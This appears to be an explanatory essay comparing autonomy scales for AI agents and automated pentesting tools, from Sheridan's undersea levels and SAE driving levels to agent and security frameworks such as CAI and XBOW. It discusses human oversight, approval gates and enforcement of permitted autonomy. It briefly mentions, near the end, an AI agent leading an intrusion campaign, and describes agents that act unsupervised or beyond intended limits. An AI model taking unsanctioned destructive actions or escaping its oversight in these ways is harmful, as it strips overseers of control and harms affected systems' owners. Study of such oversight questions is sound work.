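# Autonomy levels for AI agents and security tools, and what they show about operational risk

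## What an autonomy level measures and where the scales came from

An autonomy level is a grade on a scale of how far a system acts without a person's involvement. Engineers drew up the early scales for remotely controlled machines. The car industry later wrote its own for driving, and researchers and companies now publish them for AI agents and automated security tools. The grade describes only the supervision, and danger also depends on other things. Many readers take a high grade as a warning of danger, reasoning that an unsupervised system has nobody to catch its mistakes, and they may be right.

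Software with little autonomy can be more dangerous than software with a lot. Suppose an engineer at a software company means to clear out a test database but types the command into the wrong window and deletes the production database, which customers depend on. At the same company, an AI agent reads log files all night without supervision, choosing which file to open next. The agent is more autonomous, because the database software did only what the engineer ordered. But the command is far more dangerous as long as the agent can only read. The comparison gets harder if the agent can also restart servers, or if the logs contain passwords and the agent can send email, even though the amount of supervision hasn't changed.

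### Basic terms

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The term has no settled definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. A tool is a function that the agent can call to fetch information or send it somewhere. A tool call is the part of the agent's output that runs a tool, and a bad plan remains text until the agent makes one.

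Automation is the older and wider term. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human-factors standard, applies it to any device or system that independently does a job people used to do. A nightly backup script and the log-reading agent both fit. Automation follows steps that a person wrote in advance, while an autonomous system chooses its own. Writers do not keep to this distinction, and much of the older literature uses "levels of automation" where newer authors would say "autonomy".

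A human is in the loop when a person must approve an action before it happens, and on the loop when a person watches and can step in. An approval gate is the point where an action waits for a person's approval, such as a prompt where an engineer must confirm a deletion. The engineer who typed the command decided on the deletion and started it herself, rather than approving or watching the tool's action. The tool only carried out the command, so the deletion was a low-autonomy action.

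Operational risk is the chance and size of loss from running a system, through error, failure or misuse. The size depends heavily on blast radius, meaning how much a single wrong action can damage, and on reversibility, meaning whether someone can undo the action before its damage spreads. A company that deletes a database might lose an afternoon restoring it from a tested, hour-old backup, but without the backup it may go out of business.

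*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) sorts an organisation's AI agents into risk tiers and scores these properties separately, as three of twelve dimensions. The autonomy score runs from a human in the loop for every action to no real-time oversight. Blast radius runs from a single user to the whole enterprise or the public, and reversibility from fully reversible to irreversible or cascading. The log-reading agent would get the worst score for autonomy and could get the best for the other two. The deletion would get roughly the opposite scores.

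### From undersea vehicles to four separate functions

Most autonomy scales descend from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a technical report that reviews how a human operator and a computer can share the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. Nobody could then build a robot to do such work alone, so the practical question was how much computer help to add to a machine that a person operated.

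Their answer included a list of ten levels, which later authors have restated many times with small changes. In the common version, the person makes every decision and takes every action at level 1, with no help from the computer. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. From level 7 to level 9 the computer acts first. Afterwards, it always reports to the person at level 7, reports only on request at level 8, and reports only if its own rules call for it at level 9. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

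Level 5 is what is now called an approval gate, and level 6 is close to what is now called a human on the loop. But the list describes only how a decision passes between a person and a computer, not what the decision is about, so picking up a rock sample and cutting a cable can both be level 6.

Two decades after the single list, Sheridan co-wrote *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides a system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has a separate level for each function instead of one overall level. The log-reading agent is close to fully automatic in acquiring and analysing information, but it may carry out nothing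 beyond writing a summary. In the case of the fatal database command, the engineer gathered and analysed the information and decided what to do, and the software then carried out the deletion instantly and completely.

The model was meant to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. Parasuraman and colleagues told them to look mainly at the effects on people: mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Designers were then to consider the automation's reliability and the risks that follow from its decisions and actions. Possible harm is therefore one factor in choosing a level, but the level alone doesn't show how much harm is possible. If designers chose carefully, they would give the most automation to functions where errors do little harm, and high levels might go with low stakes.

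### The six driving levels

Most later scales imitate one written for cars. SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued its standard J3016 in 2014 and has revised it several times since. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) bases its definitions on a division of the driving task. One part is steering, accelerating and braking. Another is watching the road and responding to what happens there. The fallback, which is separate from the driving task, means taking over when the system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for. Those conditions, such as certain roads, speeds or weather, are called its operational design domain.

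| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system, which handles one of the two | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person who stays ready to take over | Limited |
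| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled person could drive |

The two most important boundaries are between Levels 2 and 3, where the duty to watch the road moves from the driver to the system, and between Levels 3 and 4, where the duty to take over moves as well. A person in a Level 4 car is therefore a passenger and may sleep. Readers have often confused Levels 3 and 4. Clarifying the difference was a chief aim of the 2021 revision, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), and the September 2026 revision used plainer descriptions for the same purpose. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) describes Level 3 as automated driving with "human driving needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction", whereas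 at Level 4 human driving is "not needed to mitigate risk".

Although that last phrase sounds like a safety rating, the 2026 edition also states that the document "is not a safety standard". The 2021 text gives more detail. It classes a feature that sometimes needs a remote person to take over as Level 3 rather than Level 4, and SAE International adds that this does not imply the feature is "unsafe". The committee describes the levels as categories and says Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3 or Level 2. That is a little hard to accept of a scale numbered from 0 to 5, on which each step up gives the system another duty or lifts a restriction. The levels are ordered by how they divide the labour, and the committee denies only that they are ordered by merit.

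The details of the standard support the denial. A manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, and the committee holds that no set of tests could verify it conclusively. The level therefore describes the role a person is supposed to play. Under the standard, a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still classed as the person ready to take over. A prototype that its maker intends as Level 4 is Level 4 even while a trained test driver sits behind the wheel and monitors it constantly. Whether the user is asleep or a test driver is watching matters a good deal in judging how likely a crash is, but neither affects the level, and this limits what crash records by driving level can show.

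The conditions in which a system operates matter as much as its role. The committee calls the two "orthogonal" and admits that its taxonomy merges them for simplicity. Its example is the driverless airport shuttle, which has run on enclosed tracks for decades and counts as Level 4, even though Level 3 driving on open roads in bad weather is a much harder technical problem.

J3016 also leaves out automatic emergency braking, which is designed to prevent crashes, because the scale covers only systems that drive on a sustained basis and emergency braking acts only for a moment. A car with excellent emergency braking and a car with none can therefore both be at Level 0.

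SAE's engineers avoid the word "autonomous" because it implies self-government. They argue that driving systems run on algorithms and obey their users' commands, and that many depend on communication with outside parties. Most later scales have kept the numbered levels but still use the term.

### The objection to a single ladder

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommended giving up levels of autonomy. Its task force had reviewed many studies of such levels that the Department of Defense had paid for. In their covering letter to the board's report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, the co-chairs call the studies "counter-productive" because the levels drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with its operator. The levels also wrongly implied that machine intelligence comes in discrete steps,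 and that a vehicle can run at one level for an entire mission.

The objection about missions follows from the Board's definition of autonomy, which Bornstein (2015) quotes in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* as a capability that lets a particular action of a system be automatic or, within set boundaries, "self-governing". If autonomy belongs to particular actions, a single grade for the whole machine is bound to mislead. For example, a drone may take off by itself, fly to a point its operator picked, and release a weapon only on a human order. Instead of levels, the Board proposed a framework for deciding which mental tasks go to the person and which to the computer. This division could change between phases of a mission and between ranks in the chain of command.

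The Board objected to levels because they did not help people design systems, not because of danger. It wanted more autonomy in the armed forces, which it thought were using the technology too little. Still, the point about phases also applies to risk. If an agent reads logs for six hours and then restarts a server, only the restart is dangerous, and an average level for the whole run would hide that.

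Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist, objects in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* to placing autonomy on a single scale, where more automation always means less human control. He thinks designers can often provide high levels of both, as with surgical robots that let surgeons make more precise cuts, and he would plot automation and control on separate axes. He makes the same criticism of SAE's levels. This seems unfair for steering, which either the driver or the software has to do, but he is right about collision avoidance, which adds automation and leaves the driver in charge.

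Shneiderman's chart does not rank danger either. It puts clocks and mousetraps in the same corner as land mines, because all three have little automation and little human control. He sees hazards in both excessive automation and excessive human control. His example of excessive automation is the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the manual did not describe and which pilots had no training to override. Excessive human control, he writes, "allows people to make deadly mistakes", and his remedy is the interlock, a mechanism that blocks an action in the wrong circumstances. On jet aircraft, for example, pilots cannot engage reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear detects that the plane is on the ground. The engineer with the wrong window open needed a similar mechanism. Shneiderman argues from well-chosen examples and does not measure how often each kind of failure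 occurs.

Shneiderman quotes Sheridan, one of the inventors of the levels, as saying in 2000 that the published levels "have been taken more seriously than were expected". Researchers have since argued over whether levels predict how operators behave. Replying to comments by Kaber, a fellow researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that the existing models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that predictions often differ from real-life observations. If levels don't reliably predict operators' behaviour, they predict the resulting losses even less reliably.

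People defend autonomy levels mostly as a shared vocabulary. SAE's committee intends its levels to clarify the driver's role, settle which systems a law covers, give engineers a framework for specifications, and save time in conversation. Regulators do use the levels to define what a rule covers. China published its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving in 2026, and it applies to Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). The levels determine which systems must comply, while the standard's requirements define what counts as safe.

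Liu and colleagues go further and rate any agent at the top of their five-level autonomy scale, where the user can only monitor it, as high risk whatever its scores on their twelve other dimensions. They chose this cautious rule so that an average would not hide one serious hazard, and they cite earlier work by Chan and colleagues, who argued that both the likelihood and the severity of harm grow with the agency people give a system. But a top score on any of the twelve dimensions also makes an agent high risk. The agent that reads logs unwatched is in the highest tier because of its autonomy, and a coding assistant that deletes databases only on a person's explicit order is in the same tier because nobody can reverse the deletions.

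## Scales for general-purpose AI agents

Liu and colleagues borrowed their five-level autonomy scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay from the University of Washington. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They name each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The user is whoever makes the initial request, and may be another AI agent.

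### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues explain the levels with a single imaginary agent. It can browse the web, run code, write documents and operate a computer through the screen, and it shares that computer with the user. The user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model, tools and request stay the same at every level, and only the user's involvement changes.

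At Level 1 the user, as operator, plans the research and does most of it. The agent acts only when the user calls on it, and it waits for approval before taking any action it has suggested itself. For example, it suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report when the user clicks a button, and offers to complete lines of code when the user starts writing an analysis of downloaded data. The user keeps control throughout and so never has to take it back. Microsoft Copilot was one of the scale's examples in 2025.

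At Level 2, the user and the agent are collaborators who both plan and act. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and divides up the work, assigning the agent the reports to read and keeping the hypotheses and data analysis. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells the user, who decides to skip it. The user can edit anything the agent produces and can take over its work at any moment, for instance if it keeps repeating the same search or cites papers that don't exist.

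At Level 3, the agent does most of the planning and work, and the user is a consultant. On a research task, for instance, the agent might propose a plan that ends with collecting data, then remove that step because the user would rather see the research questions first. As it reads, it asks which parts of the literature deserve more attention and whether its references look reliable. The user can comment, pause the agent or ask it to redo a step, but may be unable to edit its output or take over directly. Google's Gemini Deep Research was an example of a Level 3 agent.

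At Level 4, the user acts as an approver. The agent consults the user only when it is blocked or when an action is consequential enough to need permission, and the user can list in advance which actions need approval. In a data analysis task, for example, the agent shows its plan without inviting comments, chooses its own datasets, and interrupts the user to ask for a password or the key to an analysis tool. Before writing the report, it proposes a casual style with bullet points and asks the user to confirm. A Level 3 agent might instead ask what sort of report the user wants.

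At Level 5 the user is an observer. The agent plans and does all the work, works around any obstacle, and turns the original request into a finished report with code and figures. The user can read the agent's activity log, but can affect the work only by pressing an emergency switch that stops the agent.

All five versions can run code on the user's computer, so any of them could delete the user's files. They differ in when the user would find out about the command. At Level 1 the user would have requested or approved it, while at Level 5 the user might only discover it in the log afterwards. Level 4 is harder to predict, because the agent has to recognise that an action is consequential before it asks for permission. Feng and colleagues list how to make agents do this reliably as an open question.

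### Autonomy, capability and agency

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from capability and agency, which people often confuse with it. Capability is how well an agent performs, usually on benchmarks. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a mediocre one can have a lot if its tasks are simple. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which an agent's tools can expand or limit. In their example, an agent that can only call a calculator but continuously runs large volumes of calculations in the background of an application, without supervision, has high autonomy and low agency. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has low autonomy and high agency.

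The calculator agent is a clear example of a high autonomy level with little danger, since the worst it can do is get its sums wrong. But wrong sums could be expensive if a payroll program paid them out, and a list of the agent's tools would not show that risk.

Feng and colleagues recommend low autonomy for high-stakes jobs. They recommend Level 1 for expert work in which an agent's unsupervised mistakes would be serious or would leave nobody clearly accountable, and Level 4 for work with many low-stakes decisions. They think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. The exceptions they allow are closed environments, such as simulations, and material so complex that a user's involvement would only add errors.

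This is sensible advice, but it would complicate any comparison of losses between levels, because developers who follow it will put the most dangerous jobs at Level 1, and the worst accidents may happen there too. Level 1 also protects people only from what the agent might do unprompted. A Level 1 agent will still delete the database if the engineer with the wrong window open asks it to.

Feng and colleagues also doubt that an extra level of autonomy always adds much risk. They consider a Level 5 agent that can earn money by itself about as risky as a Level 4 agent that can do so once a user clicks to approve. A company's safety policy might still treat the Level 5 agent as less safe, because the Level 4 agent can't earn money alone.

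*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that the five user roles present autonomy as a design choice but don't tell a company how to make it. The paper describes a procedure, developed at ExxonMobil, that gives each system two grades. The capability level, from C1 to C5, reflects what the system is technically able to do and caps the autonomy it could exercise. The operational level, from A1 to A5, is the autonomy the company allows it in a given job (the paper's term is "allowed autonomy level"). Reviewers start from the cap and lower the operational level until they find the risk acceptable. If the risk is still unacceptable at A1, where the agent carries out only single tasks on a person's command, the system has to be redesigned.

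ExxonMobil holds two of its systems one level below their caps. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could pursue that goal without step-by-step supervision, but a bad repair could corrupt data other systems depend on, so a person supervises it and approves the consequential repairs. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company only lets it advise, partly because a wrong choice of equipment can't be undone once the equipment is in the well.

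Zheng and colleagues consider the two deployments a success but do not report how many mistakes either system made, so the cases can't show that limiting autonomy prevented losses. They do show a company setting autonomy according to the possible loss, with the lower operational level going to the system whose errors are harder to reverse.

### Scales that grade something else

An older scale, Levels of AGI (2023) by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, ties autonomy to ability. It ranks AI systems by their progress toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of mental tasks. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The paper also defines five levels of autonomy, which Lassiter and Bent describe as rising with the system's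 capabilities: tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent.

These roles describe the AI, whereas Feng and colleagues' roles describe the user. A "consultant" here is an AI that helps when somebody calls on it, but in Feng and colleagues' scheme it is a person the agent consults.

Morris and colleagues give examples of risks at their levels, including over-reliance at level 1, emotional attachment to digital companions at level 3 and mass loss of jobs at level 4. These effects of widespread use on people and society have little to do with how much damage a single wrong action can do, so the levels are of limited use for judging operational risk. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the same framework and also concentrates on ability, with a taxonomy of the human cognitive skills that an AGI system should match.

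*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) comes closer to describing operational risk by giving each system a profile of four grades. The autonomy grade, from A.0 to A.5 on a scale adapted from SAE's driving levels, measures the capacity to act without outside direction. The efficacy grade, from E.0 to E.5, measures how much the system can affect its surroundings. The other two grades measure the complexity of the goals it can pursue and the range of tasks it can handle.

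The efficacy grade combines the extent of a system's control with the kind of environment it works in. A system with intermediate control gets E.2 in a simulation, E.3 if it affects the world only through people, and E.4 if it acts on physical objects directly. A system that can only observe gets E.0 in all three environments.

They profiled four systems. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both get A.3 for autonomy. But AlphaGo gets only E.1 for efficacy because it can affect nothing except a game, while Claude gets E.3 because it can operate a computer. ChatGPT-3.5 gets A.2 and E.2, and a Waymo self-driving car gets A.4 and E.4. Apart from AlphaGo, autonomy and efficacy rise together. This gives some support for treating a high autonomy level as a warning, although four examples are too few to establish a trend.

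Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a system's efficacy to judge how much risk it poses, and its autonomy to judge how much oversight it needs. They still regard full autonomy as undesirable in itself, because it means people have lost control. They would make an exception only for a system that is contained, limited in its abilities and reliably aligned.

*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) bases its six levels on what a person has to authorise. Reavis, chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry association), offered the scale in January 2026 as a draft for discussion. At Level 0 the AI only informs people. A person approves each action at Level 1, and a whole plan or batch of actions at Level 2. At Level 3 people set boundaries, such as a spending limit of $1,000 or access to development systems but not production ones, and the agent must ask before it goes beyond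 them. At Level 4 people watch for anomalies and can shut the agent down. At Level 5 the agent sets its own goals, which Reavis thinks no company should allow today.

Reavis states that "autonomy alone doesn't determine risk". A Level 3 agent might be making changes that anyone can reverse, or it might be moving the company's money. He says that capability matters enormously, meaning the kinds of action an agent can take, which is closer to what Feng and colleagues call agency. He suggests choosing controls by autonomy and capability together, and his association already has a scoring scheme that combines autonomy with impact. Still, he treats the level as a rough guide to danger. He would require approval from someone more senior for each higher level, with executives formally accepting the risk at Level 4.

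Liu and Liu's *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, November 2026) grades much smaller units. Its clinical gradient assigns a level to each pairing of a task and an action within a particular workflow. At A0 the AI gives information, and at A1 it gives advice. At A2 it prepares an action, such as an order, which a person must authorise for that particular case before it goes out. At A3 it acts within set bounds without case-by-case authorisation, and A4 is "adaptive autonomous management". Liu and Liu call the step from A2 to A3 the delegation boundary.

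Suppose a clinic's software drafts prescriptions for a doctor to sign and sends appointment reminders by itself. The prescriptions would be at A2 and the reminders at A3, so the less dangerous action would have the higher autonomy level. A single level for the software would hide that difference.

| Scale | Question the grader answers | What gets the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, 1 to 5 | What part does the user still play? | An agent with a given model, tools and environment |
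| Morris and colleagues, 1 to 5 | What part does the AI play? | A way for people and AI to work together |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, A.0 to A.5 | How much can the system do without outside direction? | A system, which also gets three other grades |
| Zheng and colleagues, A1 to A5 | How much will the organisation allow and answer for? | An application in a given job |
| Reavis, 0 to 5 | Must a person authorise each action, a plan, or only the boundaries? | A system, or possibly each kind of action |
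| Liu and Liu, A0 to A4 | Must a person authorise this action in this case? | One task and action in a workflow |

The same agent can rank at the top of one scale and the bottom of another because the scales measure different things. The agent that reads log files all night and only writes a summary is at Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale if engineers can only watch it or switch it off. Reavis would presumably put it at Level 0, because it can only inform people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel can record both facts, with a high grade for autonomy and a low one for efficacy. A grader would still have to decide whether the agent merely observes, which is E.0, or affects the company through the engineers who read its summary. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave ChatGPT-3.5 an E.2 for that kind of influence.

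The scales also use nearly the same label to mean different things, so a manager who approves "an A3 agent" could be approving any of three arrangements. For Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, A.3 means that a system does most tasks alone but needs a person's input on critical decisions. For Zheng and colleagues, A3 means that it acts under supervision, with a safeguard such as approval or a way to undo the action. For Liu and Liu, A3 means that nobody authorises the particular case.

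Translating between scales doesn't work well either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 AI products, treats A.3 as equivalent to Level 2, where the user and the agent plan and work together. But AlphaGo is at A.3, and it chooses its moves during a match without collaborating with anyone.

### Assigning and checking a level

The developer of an agent, or the company deploying it, normally decides its level, as a carmaker does under SAE's standard, but users can change the level of many products. Staufer and colleagues applied the five user roles to their 30 products, working mainly from public documents, and often gave a product a range of levels. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got Levels 1 to 4. In its planning mode it is much like a chatbot, but a user who switches on automatic approval lets it take many steps without asking. HubSpot's business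 agents got Levels 1 to 3 while a customer was setting them up, and Level 5 once a change in the data could trigger them automatically. The Defense Science Board's complaint about vehicles, that one level can't describe a whole mission, also applies to these products.

Feng and colleagues propose that a third party issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which an agent can operate. The developer would submit a working agent together with an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The certifier, which might be a government agency, a non-profit organisation or a company, would run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

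Each certificate would cover one set of technical specifications and one environment. If the developer gave the agent a new tool, such as one that can alter a database, the certificate would lapse until the certifier had approved an updated case. This condition may be more useful for judging risk than the level, because it requires someone to keep an up-to-date record of what the agent can access.

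They suggest "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI is available to help. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it meets a chosen standard, it is at Level 5. If it falls short, the helper gives approvals, as at Level 4, then feedback, as at Level 3, and so on until the agent passes. Its level is the one that matches the least help it needs to pass.

This test fits badly with the paper's separation of autonomy from capability. An agent that usually fails when it works alone could not earn Level 5, even if its owner runs it unsupervised every night. Yet people most need to know about incompetent agents that run without supervision.

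A certificate or written policy also has no effect unless something stops the agent from exceeding it. Reavis calls it meaningless to tell an agent to change only development systems if it still has access to production. He wants software that intercepts each action and blocks any outside the permitted level. His list of open problems includes how an auditor would verify a claimed level.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried to assess autonomy without running the agent. They read the code that connects a language model to its tools and user in applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents. They graded five attributes as lower, middle or higher in autonomy. Two concern impact: the actions the system can take and the environment it runs in. The other three concern oversight: how the developer arranges the interactions between agents,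 whether a person is in the loop, and whether anyone can see what the system is doing.

Many of the answers are settings in the code. One AutoGen setting controls whether an agent asks for a person's input after every step, only when deciding whether to stop, or never. Another controls whether the agent's code runs in a container, an isolated environment that keeps it from directly altering the host computer.

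Three researchers graded ten applications this way. Eight could run arbitrary code, and seven never consulted their users. GPT-Academic always consulted its user, but it could run arbitrary code with access to both the internet and the local machine. AutoTx never consulted its user, but it had only preconfigured tools and ran in a container. A scale based on user involvement would rank AutoTx far above GPT-Academic, although GPT-Academic could do more damage to the computer it runs on. The impact grades are crude too, since a preconfigured tool gets the middle grade whether it fetches a web page or transfers money.

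Reading an agent's code takes few resources and can't cause an accident, but it misses anything that appears only in use. Feng and colleagues object that it does not capture how users and agents interact, which, by their definition, is what should be measured. Cihon and colleagues accept that the method has limits and give an example in which one agent needs approval after every mouse click and another only after it has tried several search tools. They do not think anyone can say which is more autonomous without knowing more about the actions that need approval.

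### Whether raters agree

Researchers have barely tested whether different people would give the same agent the same level. Liu and Liu say that independent evaluators still need to assess agreement on the clinical gradient, and Zheng and colleagues leave the consistency of their levels to future work. A second annotator reviewed all 1,350 entries in Staufer and colleagues' survey, and the annotators had to settle 37 discrepancies. But the entries include prices and release dates, so the low count is weak evidence that the annotators agreed about autonomy.

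AI experts agreed only moderately when they made related judgements about tasks rather than agents in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025). They judged how far AI could automate various work tasks and how much human involvement the tasks would need. Alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.54 for the first question and 0.51 for the second, even though the researchers had arranged extra reviews where ratings were far apart.

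The code inspection by Cihon and colleagues comes closest to a direct test on agents. Across all five attributes, their three raters reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, a similar measure on which 1 is again perfect agreement. They agreed most on how the developer had arranged the agents' interactions (0.67) and whether a person was in the loop (0.65). Agreement was lower on the environment (0.60) and on whether anyone could see what the system was doing (0.47), and lowest on the actions the system could take (0.30). Actions are hard to grade because developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks. The figures are rough because the inspection covered only ten applications. But the raters agreed more on how far a person was involved than on what the software could do, which is what blast radius mostly depends on.

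## Scales for automated security tools

In a penetration test, or pentest, an organisation pays testers to break into its own computers and report the weaknesses they find. Testers have used software for decades, and most of it follows steps a person wrote in advance. A scale for security tools therefore has to cover these older programs as well as AI agents. The tools also do things that would be crimes without the owner's permission, so one that works perfectly can still cause serious trouble if someone runs it on the wrong network.

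No scale has become standard. In April 2025, *CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) presented its classification of autonomy levels in cybersecurity as the first. Six months later, *SoK* (Khurana and Jain, 2025) still found no framework defining what security agents can do across the whole cycle of finding, confirming and fixing a weakness. At least two more scales followed in 2026. Many of the people who write these scales also sell security tools or services.

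### Four stages of a security test

Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, adapts SAE's driving levels to security tools. He works at Alias Robotics, which develops one of the tools he grades. His levels depend on which of four stages a tool performs by itself: planning an attack, scanning for weaknesses, exploiting them, and mitigating them with countermeasures.

| Level | Plan | Scan | Exploit | Mitigate | Examples in June 2025 |
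|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no tools | No | No | No | No | Impossible in practice |
| 1, manual tools | No | No | No | No | Metasploit, Nmap |
| 2, assisted by a language model | Yes | No | No | No | PentestGPT |
| 3, semi-automated | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | AutoPT, VulnBot |
| 4, cybersecurity AIs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | CAI |
| 5, autonomous | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

The stages alone don't distinguish Level 0 from Level 1 or Level 4 from Level 5, so Mayoral-Vilches explains the differences in his text. Level 0 means working without any computer tool, even a text editor. At Level 4 the tool handles a whole security assessment with little help, but a person still oversees it and supplies strategic judgement. At Level 5 the AI handles every task in all conditions with no human intervention. The four columns don't show this loss of human oversight, which is the change that matters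 most to anyone worried about unsupervised software.

Some ordinary tools don't fit the columns either. Nmap scans networks, yet it is at Level 1, where the tool does no scanning by itself, because a person decides on every scan. An older vulnerability scanner might crawl a website all night and flag anything that matches a known flaw, but no level describes a tool that scans without a person and doesn't plan. Mayoral-Vilches puts such scanners in the "lower levels" because they only follow predefined patterns. A "yes" in the table therefore seems to mean that the tool decides how to do the job.

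This reading fits his distinction between automation and autonomy, which he takes from robotics. He requires an autonomous system to perceive its surroundings, reason about uncertainty and adapt to situations its designers never programmed it for.

The April version of the scale ended at Level 4. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues described that level as having "full autonomy" in all the stages, under human oversight, and listed their own tool, CAI, as its only example. In June, when a competitor was already advertising a fully autonomous tool, Mayoral-Vilches kept CAI at Level 4, added Level 5 above it, and reserved the word "autonomous" for the new level.

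### XBOW and the word "autonomous"

Mayoral-Vilches thinks it is dangerous for vendors to sell automated tools as autonomous, because buyers may believe the tools can cope alone and stop supervising them. Sooner or later, an unsupervised tool will meet a situation outside its programming. This is especially likely in security because attackers look for such situations. The harm in this argument comes from a tool having less autonomy than its owner believes, so a tool accurately labeled as highly autonomous would be safer than one falsely labeled that way.

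The argument is plausible, but he does not document any buyer who cut oversight because of a label. He relies on failures in robotics and on the example of XBOW, a company whose AI agent of the same name searches for security flaws. In June 2025 the agent reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform through which companies reward outsiders for reporting flaws. In the post *The Road to Top 1*, XBOW calls the agent "fully autonomous" and writes that it "requires no human input", but also acknowledges that the company's security team reviewed the agent's nearly 1,060 reports before submitting them.

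Mayoral-Vilches places XBOW at Levels 3 to 4. He says human review of its reports rules out Level 5, because anyone who can veto the output is part of the system. XBOW attributes the review to HackerOne's policy on automated tools. If that was the only reason, the review is not evidence that the agent needed human checking. The number of reports the reviewers rejected would help show whether it did, but XBOW does not give that number.

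According to XBOW, companies had fixed 130 of the flaws it reported and accepted another 303 as real, while 158 reports were new or awaiting review. Another 208 duplicated earlier reports, 209 were merely informative, and 36 did not apply. These figures contradict the post's statement that the companies confirmed every submission as a real security issue. XBOW's staff withdrew most of the 36 that did not apply, so people were still correcting the agent after submission.

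The agent also had automated checks. For example, when it suspected it could run its own code on a web page, a separate program opened the page in a browser to see whether the code ran. In NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW attributes the agent's success to such checks and warns against trusting a language model's report of a vulnerability. Mayoral-Vilches accepts that the checks reduce false alarms but compares them to scripted tests, which can't assess a new kind of case.

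Operational risk depends more on when humans review an agent's work than on whether they review it. XBOW's staff read the reports after the agent had tested the targets, so they could stop a mistaken report from reaching a company but could not prevent an attack from crashing the company's server. Mayoral-Vilches counts any veto as human oversight, even one that comes too late to prevent damage.

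People helped choose the targets earlier in the process. XBOW used language models and some manual work to interpret the rules of each company's programme, and it built extra software to pick the most promising systems. One programme still expelled XBOW because the rules did not allow "automatic scanners". CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting* reports that outside practitioners thought such a tool still needed some human input.

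### After the June 2025 verdict

Mayoral-Vilches wrote in June 2025 that no Level 5 system existed and that the level might remain theoretical. The tools have changed since then, including his own examples. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) describes CAI as working from start to finish without human intervention, with optional human oversight. It adds that PentestGPT, the example of Level 2, had become an agent that could also run without a person by January 2026. The paper repeats the warning about exaggerated claims of autonomy.

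Attackers use agents too. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by the security company Irregular, discusses Anthropic's report on an intrusion campaign led by an AI agent. Irregular concludes that a general-purpose model with ordinary security tools can do much of the work of an advanced team of intruders.

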